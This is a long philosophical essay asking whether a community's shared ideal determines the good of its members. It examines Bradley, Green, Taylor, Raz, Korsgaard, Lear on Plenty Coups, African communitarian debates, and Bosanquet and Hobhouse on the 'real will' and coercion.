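The father would still have to know which institutions are good, and he could hardly learn that by asking each people about its own. Hegel's later book offers a standard by arguing that institutions have authority because people can be free in them. Hegel adds that explaining how a law arose does not justify it. He says that a Roman rule could follow consistently from the power Roman fathers had over their families and still be contrary to right. Hegel therefore holds the membership claim too. A people's institutions settle most of what its members ought to do, but they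 have to meet a standard of freedom that the people did not choose.

Bradley illustrates this by following an English child from birth. The child inherits qualities from his parents and their families. At first he does not distinguish himself from his mother and nurse. Then he learns a language, and with it the ideas and feelings of the people who speak it. By the time he can think of himself as separate, his idea of himself is full of other people. Bradley says that if we took away everything the grown man shares with others, what remained would be neither an Englishman nor a man. In his view, nobody has ever met the "individual" who owes nothing to his community, and a man who turns against the life he shares with others "turns against himself".

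To realize himself, therefore, the man has to fill his station, meaning his place in a family, a profession and a state. Bradley writes that the state, through its laws and even more through its spirit, gives him the life "which he does live and ought to live". He thinks this improves on Kant's idea of duty for duty's sake in two ways. A station defines a man's duties, and it already exists in the world, while a purely inner ideal might never take effect. A schoolmaster who teaches well can see his ideal at work in the school. Even marriage, which seems to depend entirely on what two people happen to want, shapes them as much as they shape it.

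Herder and Hegel each recognize something above the people's ideal. Bradley mentions nothing above it in his sentence about the state, and if he had written nothing else, we would have to conclude that he accepted the source claim.

### Nietzsche's tables of values

Nietzsche published "On the Thousand and One Goals", a chapter of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in 1883, the year Green's *Prolegomena* appeared. Zarathustra has visited many peoples and found that each lives by its own table of values. He says that a people must value differently from its neighbours to survive, and that it calls good whatever it finds both difficult and indispensable. The Greeks wanted to be first and to love nobody except a friend. The Persians wanted to tell the truth and to be skilled with the bow. Another people honoured father and mother, and a fourth was loyal even in evil and dangerous causes. Zarathustra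 holds that human beings created these values by valuing, rather than discovering them or receiving them from heaven.

Forster thinks Herder's account of the variation in moral feelings strongly influenced Nietzsche. But Herder believed that the good existed before the peoples who each received a part of it, whereas for Zarathustra nothing is good until somebody values it. Of the four, Nietzsche comes closest to the source claim.

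Zarathustra says that peoples were the first creators of values and that individuals became creators later. He does not conclude that people should obey their people's table of values, and he ends by complaining that mankind still has no goal. If valuing something is enough to make it good, an islander who values bookkeeping has created a value too. A defender of the source claim has to explain why this islander should live by the other islanders' values instead of his own, and the fact that theirs are older is not enough.

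### From formation to authority

Most of what these philosophers say about peoples can be made into one argument, which Bradley comes nearest to stating:

1. A community forms the selves of its members.
2. A person's good is the realization of the self.
3. So the community's ideal sets the person's good.

The first premise is hard to deny, even if Bradley exaggerates it. The second is Green and Bradley's alternative to pleasure as the standard of the good. But the conclusion does not follow, because the self in the first premise is the person as upbringing has made him, while the self in the second is the person he could and should become. A community can do a great deal to shape who someone is while knowing very little about who he could and should become.

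Sparta formed the Helots as surely as it formed the Spartans, since they learned their work, manners and fears there. If being formed by Sparta gave Sparta's ideal authority over a Helot's good, he would live best by becoming as submissive a serf as possible. Hardly anyone who accepts the two premises will want to accept that conclusion.

The conclusion needs the further premise that whatever forms a self also determines what counts as realizing it. This isn't true in general. A girl may learn arithmetic from a father who often adds wrongly, and then use what he taught her to correct him. The same is true of language, which is Bradley's own example. A child learns his words from English speakers, but they don't decide whether what he says is true, and he may use those words to say that the English are unjust.

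Bradley would reply that this treats the community as only a cause of the self. He thinks that a man's relations to others are part of what he is. Bernard Bosanquet later developed this idea into a theory of the state, and L. T. Hobhouse attacked it. If Bradley is right and a man is essentially somebody's son, his good probably includes being a good son. But his father may be quite wrong about what a good son is. Bradley's point gives a person reason to care about his relations to others, but it doesn't settle whose account of those relations he should accept.

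Hegel's argument about content is harder to answer. Someone who rejected every custom and institution at once would have no definite idea of what to do. But critics of a people seldom reject everything. An islander who objects to the way captains treat their deckhands can appeal to his people's own old songs, which may praise a captain for looking after his crew. Definite content is also not enough to make an institution good. Sparta's institutions gave the Helots very clear duties but kept them subjugated.

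It is also unclear which community is meant. A man's family, trade, church and country all helped form him, as did people in other countries whose books he has read, and they may want different things from him. Bradley later saw this difficulty. In notes published with the second edition in 1927, he says that all his evidence counts against individualism, but not all of it favors one particular community over others like it. The first edition had said that an English child is born with something of a national type. In the notes, he points out that race and nationality do not coincide, and calls it very doubtful that civilized tendencies are hereditary. He also admits that he should have explained how he got from social life in general to the state.

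### Bradley's second thoughts

"My Station and Its Duties" is the fifth of seven essays, and many readers have taken it for the whole of Bradley's ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy* traces this to Sidgwick's 1876 review and to a 1951 edition that left out three of the essays, including the sixth, "Ideal Morality". But the fifth essay ends with objections to the view it presents. Bradley admits that a man's community may be rotten, so that he can't realize himself simply by doing what it asks. He adds that people now know something of what other communities think right, which gives them a notion of goodness that isn't tied to any one time or country.

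"Ideal Morality" traces the content of the ideal self to three sources. A man's station is still the most important. The second is an ideal of social life that goes beyond what his society requires. The third is not directly social, and includes the pursuit of truth and beauty for their own sake. A painter may therefore have a duty to paint well even if nobody expects her to paint.

Scholars disagree about how far this changes Bradley's position. On the older reading, he mostly accepts the morality of one's station and adds the ideal to correct or supplement it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Babushkina (2019), who thinks this reading greatly underestimates his objections to that morality. On Babushkina's reading, a social requirement is a moral obligation only when it is justified from the ideal point of view.

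On both readings, a customs officer whose colleagues all take bribes and expect him to do the same should refuse. The readings differ about his ordinary work of inspecting cargo. On the older reading, this work is his duty because it belongs to his station, unless something is wrong with the station. On Babushkina's, it is never his duty merely because it belongs to his station, and he must also be able to justify it by the ideal. The older reading makes Bradley a defender of the membership claim, while Babushkina's moves him towards the evidence claim, since a social requirement would then be at most a sign of what one ought to do. Bradley does not hold the source claim on either reading. Babushkina's reading gives more weight to the admission that a community can be rotten, but the older one better explains why the station remains the largest part of the ideal.

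### Green's refusal

Green saw why people are tempted to look for the ideal in a nation instead of a person. The duties of a man's station limit his development, so no single life shows everything that human beings could be. People therefore find it natural to say that the human spirit fulfills itself in the achievements of great nations, or in the history of mankind as a whole.

Green answers that this only disguises the difficulty. A nation, "however exalted its mission", can have nothing in it that is not in the persons who compose it. He writes that "our ultimate standard of worth is an ideal of personal worth", and that any other value is value for, of or in a person. To speak of a nation's progress is "to use words without meaning" unless we mean that persons have become better.

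Green's reason is that we know of spirit only through our own self-consciousness, so it is contradictory to speak of a spirit that is not a self-conscious subject. He therefore thinks a national spirit can mean only a type of personal character, not "something in the air", a series of events, or God. It may be the character that people actually show when national ties unite them and they recognize those ties. Or it may be the character that, according to God's idea of the world, ought to result from their living together under the nation's institutions, whether or not anybody has attained it.

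The character that a people holds up as its own differs from both of these. The islanders may admire a fearless captain whom few of them resemble, and he may not be the best their institutions could produce. If Green is right, their picture of the captain is only an estimate of what they might become, and it may be a bad one. Green holds the evidence claim on this point.

Green also rejects the saying that a nation is merely an aggregate of individuals. He objects to the word "merely" because it suggests that people already have their moral qualities when they come together to form a nation. He thinks people have a capacity for morality but develop it only through the habits, institutions and laws that make them a nation. Without society, a person's idea of a better state of himself would be like the idea of space in someone who could neither see nor touch. A child learns to think of herself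 as a person because others treat her from the beginning as entitled to a will of her own, on condition that she recognizes the same right in them. Green says that "Without society, no persons" is as true as the claim that without persons there could be no such society as we know.

He therefore accepts the first premise of the argument from formation almost as fully as Bradley does. He avoids the conclusion because he thinks society's function is to develop persons, and that it fulfills this function only so far as it develops everyone capable of it. Presumably, he adds, that means everyone who says "I". We can measure a people's ideal by this standard even if the people has never heard of it. Sparta does badly because it did not develop the Helots, who could say "I" as well as any Spartan.

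The claim that societies exist for the development of all their members excludes the view that a people's ideal determines what is valuable for persons. The remark about personal worth would not have been enough to exclude it, because someone could hold that view and still agree that all value is value for persons.

But Green still needs an actual society to show him what the development of a person looks like, so he is vulnerable to its mistakes. He warns against philosophers who claimed to prove that the class distinctions of their own time were necessary. Yet just before this, he says that the functions of men and women necessarily differ, and that their personalities must therefore develop differently. His only argument is that mankind could not exist without the distinction between the sexes, and his claim reads more like what Victorian England expected of women than a discovery about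 their capacities. His own standard allows us to correct him, since it depends on what women can become rather than on what their people admire in them.

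## Can a shared way of life set the standard for those who live by it?

Green learned from other Victorians what it is to develop a capacity. Several later philosophers think nobody could learn this without a community. They think a way of life gives its members aims they could not otherwise have. Each defends a version of the membership claim and so has to say what the community supplies and what limits its authority.

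### Worthy and unworthy desires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor starts from the way people judge their own desires. Harry Frankfurt had argued that persons differ from other animals because they can want to have certain desires, or to be free of them. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor* explains that Taylor welcomed this idea but thought it missed a distinction. A man who eats too much cake may want to lose his craving because it makes him fat and spoils other pleasures. Taylor calls this weak evaluation, since the man would not object to the craving if it had no bad effects. If he also thinks it degrading to let his appetite rule him, he would want to lose the craving even if cake did him no harm, which Taylor calls strong evaluation. Mill's intelligent man, who refuses to become a contented fool, is a strong evaluator.

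The community supplies the words for such judgments. A child learns "cowardly" and "gracious" from other people, along with examples of what they despise and admire. If the islanders have many words for good seamanship and none for careful bookkeeping, the bookkeeper will find it hard to explain, even to himself, what is admirable about his work.

But Taylor doesn't think that a community's words make things worthy. When someone calls an act cowardly, he means that it is cowardly whatever he or his neighbours want, so they can all be mistaken, and a better vocabulary might show them something they had missed. Taylor's view is close to the evidence claim in this respect. Sadian (2009) reports that Taylor also doubts whether appeals to universal values promote solidarity in pluralistic societies. That is a separate question, because a universal value might justify a custom even if appealing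 to it in public brought nobody together.

Taylor also claims that nobody can do without strong evaluation. According to *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), he thinks an agent with no framework of this kind would be in a crisis, which he calls, perhaps misleadingly, an identity crisis. This seems too strong as a description of everyday life. A retired man may garden and play cards for years without asking whether his desires are worthy. But if he ran from a fire and left his grandson inside, he would probably be ashamed for the rest of his life, which suggests that he had always had a standard but seldom needed it.

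### Goods nobody can have alone

Taylor argues against an assumption close to McTaggart's value individualism in "Irreducibly Social Goods", an essay collected in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995). The assumption is that every public good is a sum of benefits to individuals. A dam fits this assumption well. It can't protect one house in the valley without protecting the others, but we can work out what it is worth by adding up what each household gains. The dam is also replaceable, since anything else that kept the houses dry would do.

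Taylor thinks a culture is different, because many goods are inconceivable without one. Nobody could be chivalrous, or live frankly and on equal terms with others, where people had no concept of these things. Some goods also include a shared understanding of their value. Two people are friends partly because they both understand that their friendship matters, and neither could create that shared understanding alone. Taylor concludes that if we value these goods, we must also value the culture they belong to, and not merely as a tool for producing them.

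This shows that we can't describe some goods one person at a time, but McTaggart could still say of friendship what he said of love, that its value lies in the two people. Taylor's argument also applies to bad things. A culture of honour makes duels and vendettas conceivable as well as loyalty, and we wouldn't infer that it has special value because it makes vendettas conceivable. To judge how valuable a culture is, we have to know which of the things it makes possible are worth having, and we can't learn that just from its making them possible.

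### Goals that need a practice

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, made the membership claim into a theory of well-being. In *The role of well-being* (2004), he holds that a person's well-being consists in the "wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". He had argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the goals people build their lives around depend on social forms, meaning ways of acting that are widely practised in a society.

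Raz's best-known example is bird watching. Anyone can look at birds, but a person can be a bird watcher only where people recognize such a pastime and share certain attitudes to nature. Similarly, a woman who cures her neighbour with herbs is not practising medicine as a career, the way a physician does. He thinks such pursuits are too dense for anybody to invent or write down in full. People learn what a doctor or a friend does by living among doctors and friends, and they pick up far more than they could put into words.

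The community therefore supplies the goals, but it does not determine whether they are worth pursuing. Raz argues that a lifelong gambler has a less successful life than a farmer who looks after his livestock, even if the gambler is successful and his society has many casinos. People pursue goals because they think them worthwhile, and if they are wrong about that, success does them less good than they suppose.

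In his Tanner Lectures, Raz puts the same limit in more general terms by distinguishing local relativism from radical social relativism. A local relativist thinks that universal values apply to people through standards that vary from place to place. For instance, it is good everywhere to show respect for a host, but doing so might require a guest to take off his shoes in one country and keep them on in another. Raz says that even a thoroughgoing local relativist does not hold that "Man is the measure of all value". A radical relativist rejects universal values and holds that every standard is valid only where people practise it, or subject to some other social condition. The membership claim is a local relativism about the good life, and the source claim is a radical one.

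On Raz's view, the bookkeeper has a social form to live by because the island has traders and ledgers, and the sailors' low opinion of that form doesn't make it worthless. It would be harder for him if he wanted to be a concert pianist and the island had no pianos. Raz allows people to depart from the forms they know by varying or combining them, but he thinks even an experimenter starts from something familiar.

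Raz may exaggerate how much of a good life depends on such forms. A castaway who watched the stars every night and worked out how the planets move would have gained something, even though no society recognized his pastime. Raz could answer that the castaway learned to care about explanations before he was shipwrecked. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis rather weak, since almost anything an adult does owes something to the people who raised him.

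### A context of choice

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka values culture because he thinks individual freedom depends on it. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), he argues that people can choose how to live only if they have options that mean something to them, and that they find those options in their culture's language and history. He therefore calls culture a "context of choice". On this view, liberals who care about choice should care whether members of a minority can keep their culture, just as they care about access to schools.

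To keep this from becoming an argument for conformity, Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any moment. In the 1960s the people of Quebec gave up much of the Catholic way of life that had been central to their idea of themselves. This transformed Quebec's character, but French-speaking Quebec still existed and still gave its members a context in which to choose. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) he concludes that a minority may claim protection against decisions of the larger society that would destroy its culture, but may not use its powers to stop its own members from questioning inherited customs.

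Of the accounts in this section, Kymlicka's gives the least authority to an ideal. On his view, the community supplies options, and its members' freedom to revise them limits its authority. The islanders' culture matters to the bookkeeper because he needs some language and some range of occupations to choose from, but their admiration for captains gives him no special reason to become one.

Jeremy Waldron objected that people need meaningful options, but those options need not all come from one culture, let alone the one they were born into. Someone may live well with Italian opera, Chinese food and stories from the Bible. Kymlicka replied that people can move between cultures but usually find it very hard, and he compared leaving one's own culture to taking a vow of poverty, which some people do but nobody may demand of them. This is a good reason to protect cultures, but it depends on how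 attached people are to their own ways of life, which varies, and it doesn't address whatever might make one way of life better than another.

### A description under which one values oneself

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws on Kant, gives communities a larger role. She starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it really gives them a reason to act. They need a principle to answer that question, and Korsgaard thinks the principle a person uses expresses an idea of who she is. She calls this idea a practical identity and defines it as "a description under which you value yourself". Someone may value herself as a mother, a Catholic, a Pole and a psychiatrist, and each of these gives her reasons to act. As a psychiatrist, for example, she needs no further argument for keeping a patient's secret. A person would rather die than violate the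 obligations that come from the identities that matter most to her, because if she did, she could no longer think of herself as someone whose life was worth living.

The community supplies most of the descriptions by which people identify themselves, and these have changed over time. Korsgaard says that people who thought in terms of sin saw themselves as souls in the eyes of God, and that where people thought in terms of dishonour, a man's identity was his reputation in a small social world. She links the modern idea of moral wrongness to the Enlightenment, when people began to identify themselves by their relation to humanity as a whole.

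So far the account would suit a Spartan very well. But Korsgaard argues that particular identities rest on a more general one:

1. A person can't act without reasons, and she gets her reasons from some practical identity.
2. She needs a practical identity because she is human, that is, an animal that reflects on its impulses.
3. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must think it matters that human beings have identities and live up to them.
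4. So she must value her own humanity.

Korsgaard argues that philosophers who say people need close ties to a particular community are themselves appealing to a need that all human beings share. A patriot who argues that everyone needs a homeland has, at least for a moment, thought of himself as a human being who happens to have a particular homeland.

One objection is that the last step does not follow, because something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. Medicines would be worthless if nobody were ever ill, but a doctor who values medicines need not value illness. Korsgaard has since argued that she does not need such a general principle. She says that to value a person is to treat what that person chooses as worth pursuing, and that everyone already treats their own choices this way.

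Another objection is that the argument gives each person a reason to value only her own humanity. A Spartan may grant that he has to value his, and that a Helot has to value the Helot's, and still deny that this gives him any reason to treat Helots well. Korsgaard answers that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. Someone who calls out to me makes me stop and consider what he wants, whether or not I had chosen to take an interest in him. This is true of people who live side by side and speak to one another, as Spartans and Helots did. But a master may fully understand what a slave wants without thinking it a reason to do anything.

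G. A. Cohen asked about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself if he spared a man he was supposed to kill. Korsgaard admitted that the code obligates him in a real sense, though she thought he would give it up if he reflected far enough. This admission is uncomfortable because it makes the limit on a community's ideal depend on an argument the Mafioso has never heard, and until he hears it, his identity still gives him obligations. Korsgaard also says that the more basic identity does not always override the particular ones, but doesn't explain how to settle conflicts between them. Her account works best for people who already reflect and want their various loyalties to fit together.

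### After the buffalo

Korsgaard derives obligations from identities that a person can violate. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear wrote about people who lost an identity without violating it. The Crow of the western United States had lived by hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes. Near the end of the nineteenth century, according to The New York Review of Books, they gave up this life more or less under pressure and moved to a reservation. In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, described the change. When the buffalo went away, he said, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again. He added, "After this nothing happened."

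Taken literally, the sentence was false, since Plenty Coups became a successful farmer and won awards for it. Lear tells an interviewer in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that the sentence upset him as soon as he heard it quoted at a lecture. He forgot about it for years, then wrote a book asking what it would mean if it were true.

His answer depends on what the Crow admired. A review in Normale News explains that their greatest honours went to men who had performed many coups, which is how Plenty Coups got his name. In a typical coup, a warrior facing the enemy planted a stick in the ground to mark a line they must not pass, and then had to hold that line or die there. For the Crow, courage was above all the ability to do this.

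On the reservation, the Crow had no enemy warriors to stop and no hunting grounds to defend, so nothing a man did could count as a coup, even if he pushed a stick into the ground as warriors had before. This was a worse loss than if the government had only stopped the Crow from honouring brave men. A warrior who held his line would then still have counted a coup, just as a runner who never receives her medal has still won the race. Stealing horses from another tribe, which had been a way for young men to show their mettle, became a crime. Lear thinks the loss spread to humbler acts. Cooking a meal had been part of getting ready for a hunt or a battle, and now it was only cooking. Nothing that occurred counted any longer as an event in a Crow life.

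Hedonism and the preference view both have trouble explaining what the Crow lost. The Crow certainly suffered, and many of their desires went unsatisfied, but a young man on the reservation could not even form a sensible desire to become a great warrior. The case is strong evidence for Raz's claim that people's goals depend on social forms. The Crow's social forms disappeared within one generation, and the goals disappeared with them, even though nobody had shown that holding a line against the enemy wasn't admirable.

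Plenty Coups found a way forward in a dream from his boyhood. In the dream the buffalo vanished and strange spotted animals took their place. Then a storm blew down every tree in a forest except the one where the chickadee lived. The chickadee is a small, weak bird that listens to others and learns from their successes and failures. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow would keep their land only if they learned to listen. Plenty Coups later urged young Crow to go to school, and he negotiated for his people in Washington. In 1921 he laid his coup stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier.

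Lear thinks this changed what courage meant. The old ideal tied it to particular acts in battle. Plenty Coups still understood courage as facing danger and loss for the sake of something fine, but he no longer assumed that the danger had to be an armed enemy. He now had to face the fact that he could not yet say what a good life for a Crow would be. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand.

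Everything Plenty Coups used to revise the ideal was Crow, including the practice of seeking guidance in dreams, the elders who interpreted them, the chickadee and the stick. A defender of the source claim might say that the ideal had always included a way of revising it, and that no outside standard was involved. But this does not explain what Plenty Coups was hoping for. If the source claim is true, then once the old ideal no longer applied, nothing was good for the Crow until they adopted a new one, and any new one would have served equally well. Plenty Coups evidently thought that some ways of going on would be better than others, and that his people could fail to find them. He believed that this goodness was God's, and that no Crow idea of the good life had fully captured it.

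Lear's defence of Plenty Coups also relies on an outside standard. Lear compares him with Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, and criticizes the hopes placed in the Ghost Dance, a movement that promised to bring the buffalo back. To say that Plenty Coups faced reality more courageously, Lear needs an account of courage that applies to both Crow and Sioux, and he takes it from Aristotle.

We should be careful about how much we conclude from this case, because Lear claims to know only what Plenty Coups could have meant, not what he had in mind. The new ideal may also have been simply what the United States would tolerate, or an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to options that others had restricted. But anyone who raises this objection thinks the Crow could have been wrong about what was good for them, so the objection also counts against the source claim.

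### Becoming a person

Plenty Coups was a chief whose dream the elders had interpreted, but an ordinary member who rejects part of her community's ideal may have no one to support her. Philosophers writing about sub-Saharan African traditions have argued at length over how much standing she has, because they disagree about whether a community makes its members persons.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti published "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" in 1984. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* quotes his central thesis that in the African view "it is the community which defines the person as person", rather than a fixed quality such as rationality or memory. On this view, a baby is not yet a person. People become persons by degrees as they take part in communal life and carry out the duties of their social roles, and some fail to become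 persons. As evidence, Menkiti pointed out that speakers of English and many other languages call a baby "it", and that African communities mourn an old person with elaborate rites but a child with very few.

Kwame Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both pieces of evidence. Akan, a language of Ghana, has no separate neuter pronoun for living things, and the Ga-Dangme languages use one pronoun for old men, children and stones, so if pronouns determined who is a person, old men would not be persons either. The size of a funeral reflects what the dead person achieved. Parents hold back their grief for a child because some Akan believe that too much of it will make the mother infertile or prevent the child from being reborn.

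Gyekye agrees that the community comes first in some sense. In an Akan maxim, a person is not a palm tree, complete in himself. People are born into a community without choosing it and find their goals there. Gyekye calls the community the context in which a person works out his plans, in almost the same words as Kymlicka. But he holds that people are also by nature rational and capable of virtue and choice. A community discovers and nurtures these capacities but does not create them, so it can only partly define a person. People strive for social status, not personhood, and they remain persons if they fail to get that status or lose it.

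The Akan say of a cruel or selfish man that he is "not a person". Gyekye takes this to be a moral judgment that presupposes the capacity for virtue, since nobody would reproach a horse this way. That brings him closer to Menkiti than he admits. In *Matolino's misunderstanding of Menkiti's African moral view of the person and community*, Ikuenobe (2017) defends Menkiti against the charge that he was making a metaphysical claim about what persons are made of, and reads him as describing a moral achievement. If this is right, both philosophers can say that everyone is a person in one sense and that people become persons, more or less fully, in another. They would still differ over who judges the achievement. Menkiti ties it to obligations that the community defines, whereas Gyekye thinks an individual can ask whether those obligations are good.

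### Identity and solidarity

Thaddeus Metz, an American philosopher who has spent much of his career in South Africa, looks for value in relations between people. In "Toward an African Moral Theory", which he revised for Ukpokolo (2017), *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*, he lists twelve moral judgments and asks which principle best explains them all. He takes six to be common to Africans and Westerners, such as that it is wrong to break a promise for a small gain. He takes the other six to be more widespread in Africa, such as that a community should seek consensus instead of outvoting a minority.

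Metz thinks the most common interpretation of African ethics is that people should realize themselves, or become more fully human, through community with others. This is strikingly close to Green's view, and Metz has two objections to it. First, it might give someone who needs a kidney to go on living, and so to go on developing his social nature, a reason to kill for one. Second, even if the theory could avoid this result, it would give the wrong explanation of why we should help people. We should help them because it is good for them, but a self-realization theory implies that the ultimate reason is that helping makes the helper a better person. Green would reply that the helper's good is not distinct from the good of the people helped, but this was the weakest part of his theory.

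Metz prefers the principle that right actions promote harmony, which has two parts. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", accept one another as members, have common ends and coordinate their efforts. They have solidarity, or good will, when they care about one another and help for the other's sake. Identity alone is not worth much. The members of the party that enforced apartheid had a strong sense of "we", but Metz thinks that even a member had better reason to dissolve the party than to support it. Good will without identity is better but incomplete. He imagines two strangers in separate rooms who press buttons that bring each other meals or money, without knowing who their benefactor is. They have no life in common, even though they help each other. Metz concludes that a loving family is the better model.

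Metz's example of apartheid sets a limit that holds however enthusiastic people are about their own ideal. It also separates him from communitarians who think that a community's norms bind whoever is born into it. In *A Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2022) says he does not think a view should be believed "if and only if it is African". He leaves ancestors out of the foundations of his theory because philosophers elsewhere could not accept them, and bases it instead on people's capacity to commune, or to take part in relations of identity and solidarity.

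Metz therefore uses a tradition much as the evidence claim recommends, as a source of insights that anyone can test. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, questions the sense in which Metz's theory is still African. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz refuses to derive morality from claims about what exists, yet does so when he derives people's moral status from their capacities. If she is right, he needs another reason for leaving the ancestors out. He can still say that more of his audience believes in capacities than in ancestors, but that doesn't bear on which belief is true.

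### Judging a dissenter

Imagine a village where widows must sit apart at a yearly rite and beg forgiveness for their husbands' deaths. One woman refuses to take part and says publicly that the rite is cruel.

On Menkiti's account, her refusal counts against her, because people attain personhood by carrying out their obligations to the community, including the rite. He also describes personhood as a "widened maturity of ethical sense", and her objection may well show more of this maturity than her neighbours' obedience does. But if the community defines her obligations, she can't use her maturity to justify her refusal until the others come to see refusing as something a mature person would do.

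Gyekye would let her judge the rite for herself. He says that people may find some of what they inherit "inelegant, undignifying or unenlightening", and that they may amend or reject it. He argues that a culture could not develop without people who do this. But he also puts duties before rights, and thinks that a community may occasionally override individual rights to protect its own good. The elders might claim that her speeches threaten the village's unity. Gyekye can answer that human dignity sets a limit, but he gives no rule for telling when the good of the community is really threatened. In a quarrel like this one, the elders will probably decide that.

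Metz gives some weight to whether behaviour upsets communal norms, which counts against her refusal. But the rite humiliates the widows, and a shared identity at their expense is not the harmony he values. Her protest might bring about a better one. He also suggests forbidding people to use division and ill will as means to harmony, which would protect her from neighbours who wanted to shame her into silence. A village that seeks consensus can't just outvote her, although everyone may press the last dissenter to give way. Molefe, in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, objects that Metz's reliance on relationships fails to value the individual for her own sake. The objection is serious if her claim to a hearing depends on the harmony that results, but less so on the later version of the theory, which requires people to respect her capacity for harmonious relationships even while she is disrupting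 them. She might still want to be respected for more than that capacity.

The bookkeeper is a different kind of dissenter, because he has no criticism of sailing and just wants to do something else. Metz describes Augustine Shutte's account of a survey of nuns in a convent where the Germans went on knitting after their chores while the Africans sat and talked. The Africans thought the Germans cared too much about practical matters and too little about people. Metz could similarly fault a bookkeeper who stays with his ledgers while everyone else is on the quay to welcome the fleet, without concluding that he must go to sea.

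Metz's conditions for a shared identity also help to determine when someone born into a people no longer lives by its ideal, which the membership claim leaves open. If the bookkeeper still says "we" when the ships come home, and the sailors still count him as one of them, he shares some of their ends and their norms have some claim on him. If he no longer does, there is much less reason to think the ideal settles anything about his good. His neighbours would still owe him good will, since Metz does not reserve it for people who already share an identity.

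## Does placing the true self in the people license coercion?

The bookkeeper's neighbours may owe him good will and still think he ought to be at sea. If they carried him onto a boat while he protested, most people would say they had taken away his freedom, whatever the voyage did for him. But there is an argument for saying that they had left him free:

1. A person has a real will, which can differ from what he wishes at the moment.
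2. The real will is rational, so it is consistent with itself and with the real wills of other people.
3. The institutions of his community, and above all its state, express this rational will.
4. So when the state compels him to obey, he does what he really wills and is free.

Rousseau drew this conclusion in *The Social Contract* (1762), where he wrote that the community will force anyone who disobeys the general will "to be free". Bernard Bosanquet, who had studied under Green at Oxford, worked out the reasoning behind it in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899). According to *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, his central concern was to explain how people can govern themselves under laws that may go against their wishes and that the police enforce.

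### Bosanquet's real will

Bosanquet starts from two cases in Mill. Mill would let a bystander hold a man back from an unsafe bridge, since the man does not want to fall into the river. He also thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Bosanquet infers that even Mill recognized a difference between what a person is trying to do and what he really wills. He says that a disaster at the launch of the warship *Albion* in June 1898 happened because nobody used enough force to hold back the eager crowd.

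Bosanquet then argues that the difference is present in everything we do. No single desire contains all that a person wants. A man who wants another drink tonight may also want to be fit for work tomorrow and to keep his wife's trust. To find out what he wills, we would have to correct each of his wants against the others, and then correct the result to harmonize with what other people want. Bosanquet admits that after enough correction a person would not recognize his own will.

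Bosanquet thinks other people's wants matter here because a person's true interest is always partly an interest in something he shares with others. His example is the Athenians, who had to decide whether to divide the revenue from their silver mines among the citizens or spend it on a fleet, as Themistocles proposed. They built the fleet, and it fought at Salamis. If every citizen had voted for his own share instead, the vote would have been unanimous, but Athens would not have had the fleet it needed. Rousseau called such a sum of private interests the will of all, as opposed to the general will.

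Nobody could make the whole correction in his head. Bosanquet thinks history has done much of it by trial and error, and he calls the habits and institutions of a community "the standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose it". These habits and institutions are incomplete, but much less so than the ideas in one person's mind at a given moment. A man who resents a law may therefore be resisting something he wills on the whole.

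Bosanquet argues that the state should use force only to remove obstacles to the best life, not to make people good. In his view, force can secure only outward actions, together with the intention needed to perform them. If a man pays his debts because he fears the bailiff, paying them does not improve his character. The state may remove an obstacle by compelling parents to send their children to school, but it can't produce good character by punishing and rewarding people. In practice, Bosanquet was more suspicious of state welfare than many of his critics were.

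This is a real limit, but it depends on how force affects a person's motives. Bosanquet denies that the problem with force is that it comes from other people, since he thinks a person's own obsessions can be just as hostile to their will.

### Hobhouse and John Jones

The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse, who held Hegel's theory of the state partly responsible for the First World War, attacked the whole argument in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918). He objects first to its use of the word "real". If a man sets his heart on something that will disappoint him, his mistaken choice is as real as his later disappointment. Nor does he will everything that his choice implies. When someone points out a consequence he had not seen, he may recoil from it, and then he has a different will.

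Hobhouse imagines showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the perfectly consistent life that Bosanquet says he really wills. Jones might reject it with scorn because it leaves no room for his appetites or his desire to get the better of people. If we told him these desires contradict one another, he might answer, "Consistency be hanged!" To win him over, we would have to change his feelings as well as his opinions. Hobhouse thinks Jones could change in this way, but that he does not yet have the will he would have afterward. Bosanquet can't reply that the rational will lies deeper than these passing moods, because a lawless passion may go as deep in a man as his sense of duty.

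Hobhouse accepts that people with perfectly rational wills would agree on their principles, but they would still be separate selves. A father whose child has toothache feels pity or anxiety, not the toothache. Hobhouse thinks force is dangerous because of this separateness. A man who masters his own craving undergoes the hardship and gets the benefit himself, whereas people who impose a penalty on someone else do not suffer it and may have no idea how strong a craving they are punishing.

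He also denies that institutions express a common will. He sees them as the result of clashes among innumerable wills, in which the stronger side has often won. The English peasantry, for example, did not will the enclosure of their land. He says that if a society has a mind at all, it is like that of a sea anemone, in which one tentacle may learn to reject a useless object while another is still trying to grasp it.

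Hobhouse accepts that a law that stops a man from drinking or sends him into the army may be justified, and may even protect other kinds of freedom. But he says the man "is mocked" if we tell him that he is free in what he is compelled to do. For Hobhouse, members of a society are free when each has as much scope as is compatible with the same scope for others, and when each can have his opinion heard, neither of which requires the common decision to be his own.

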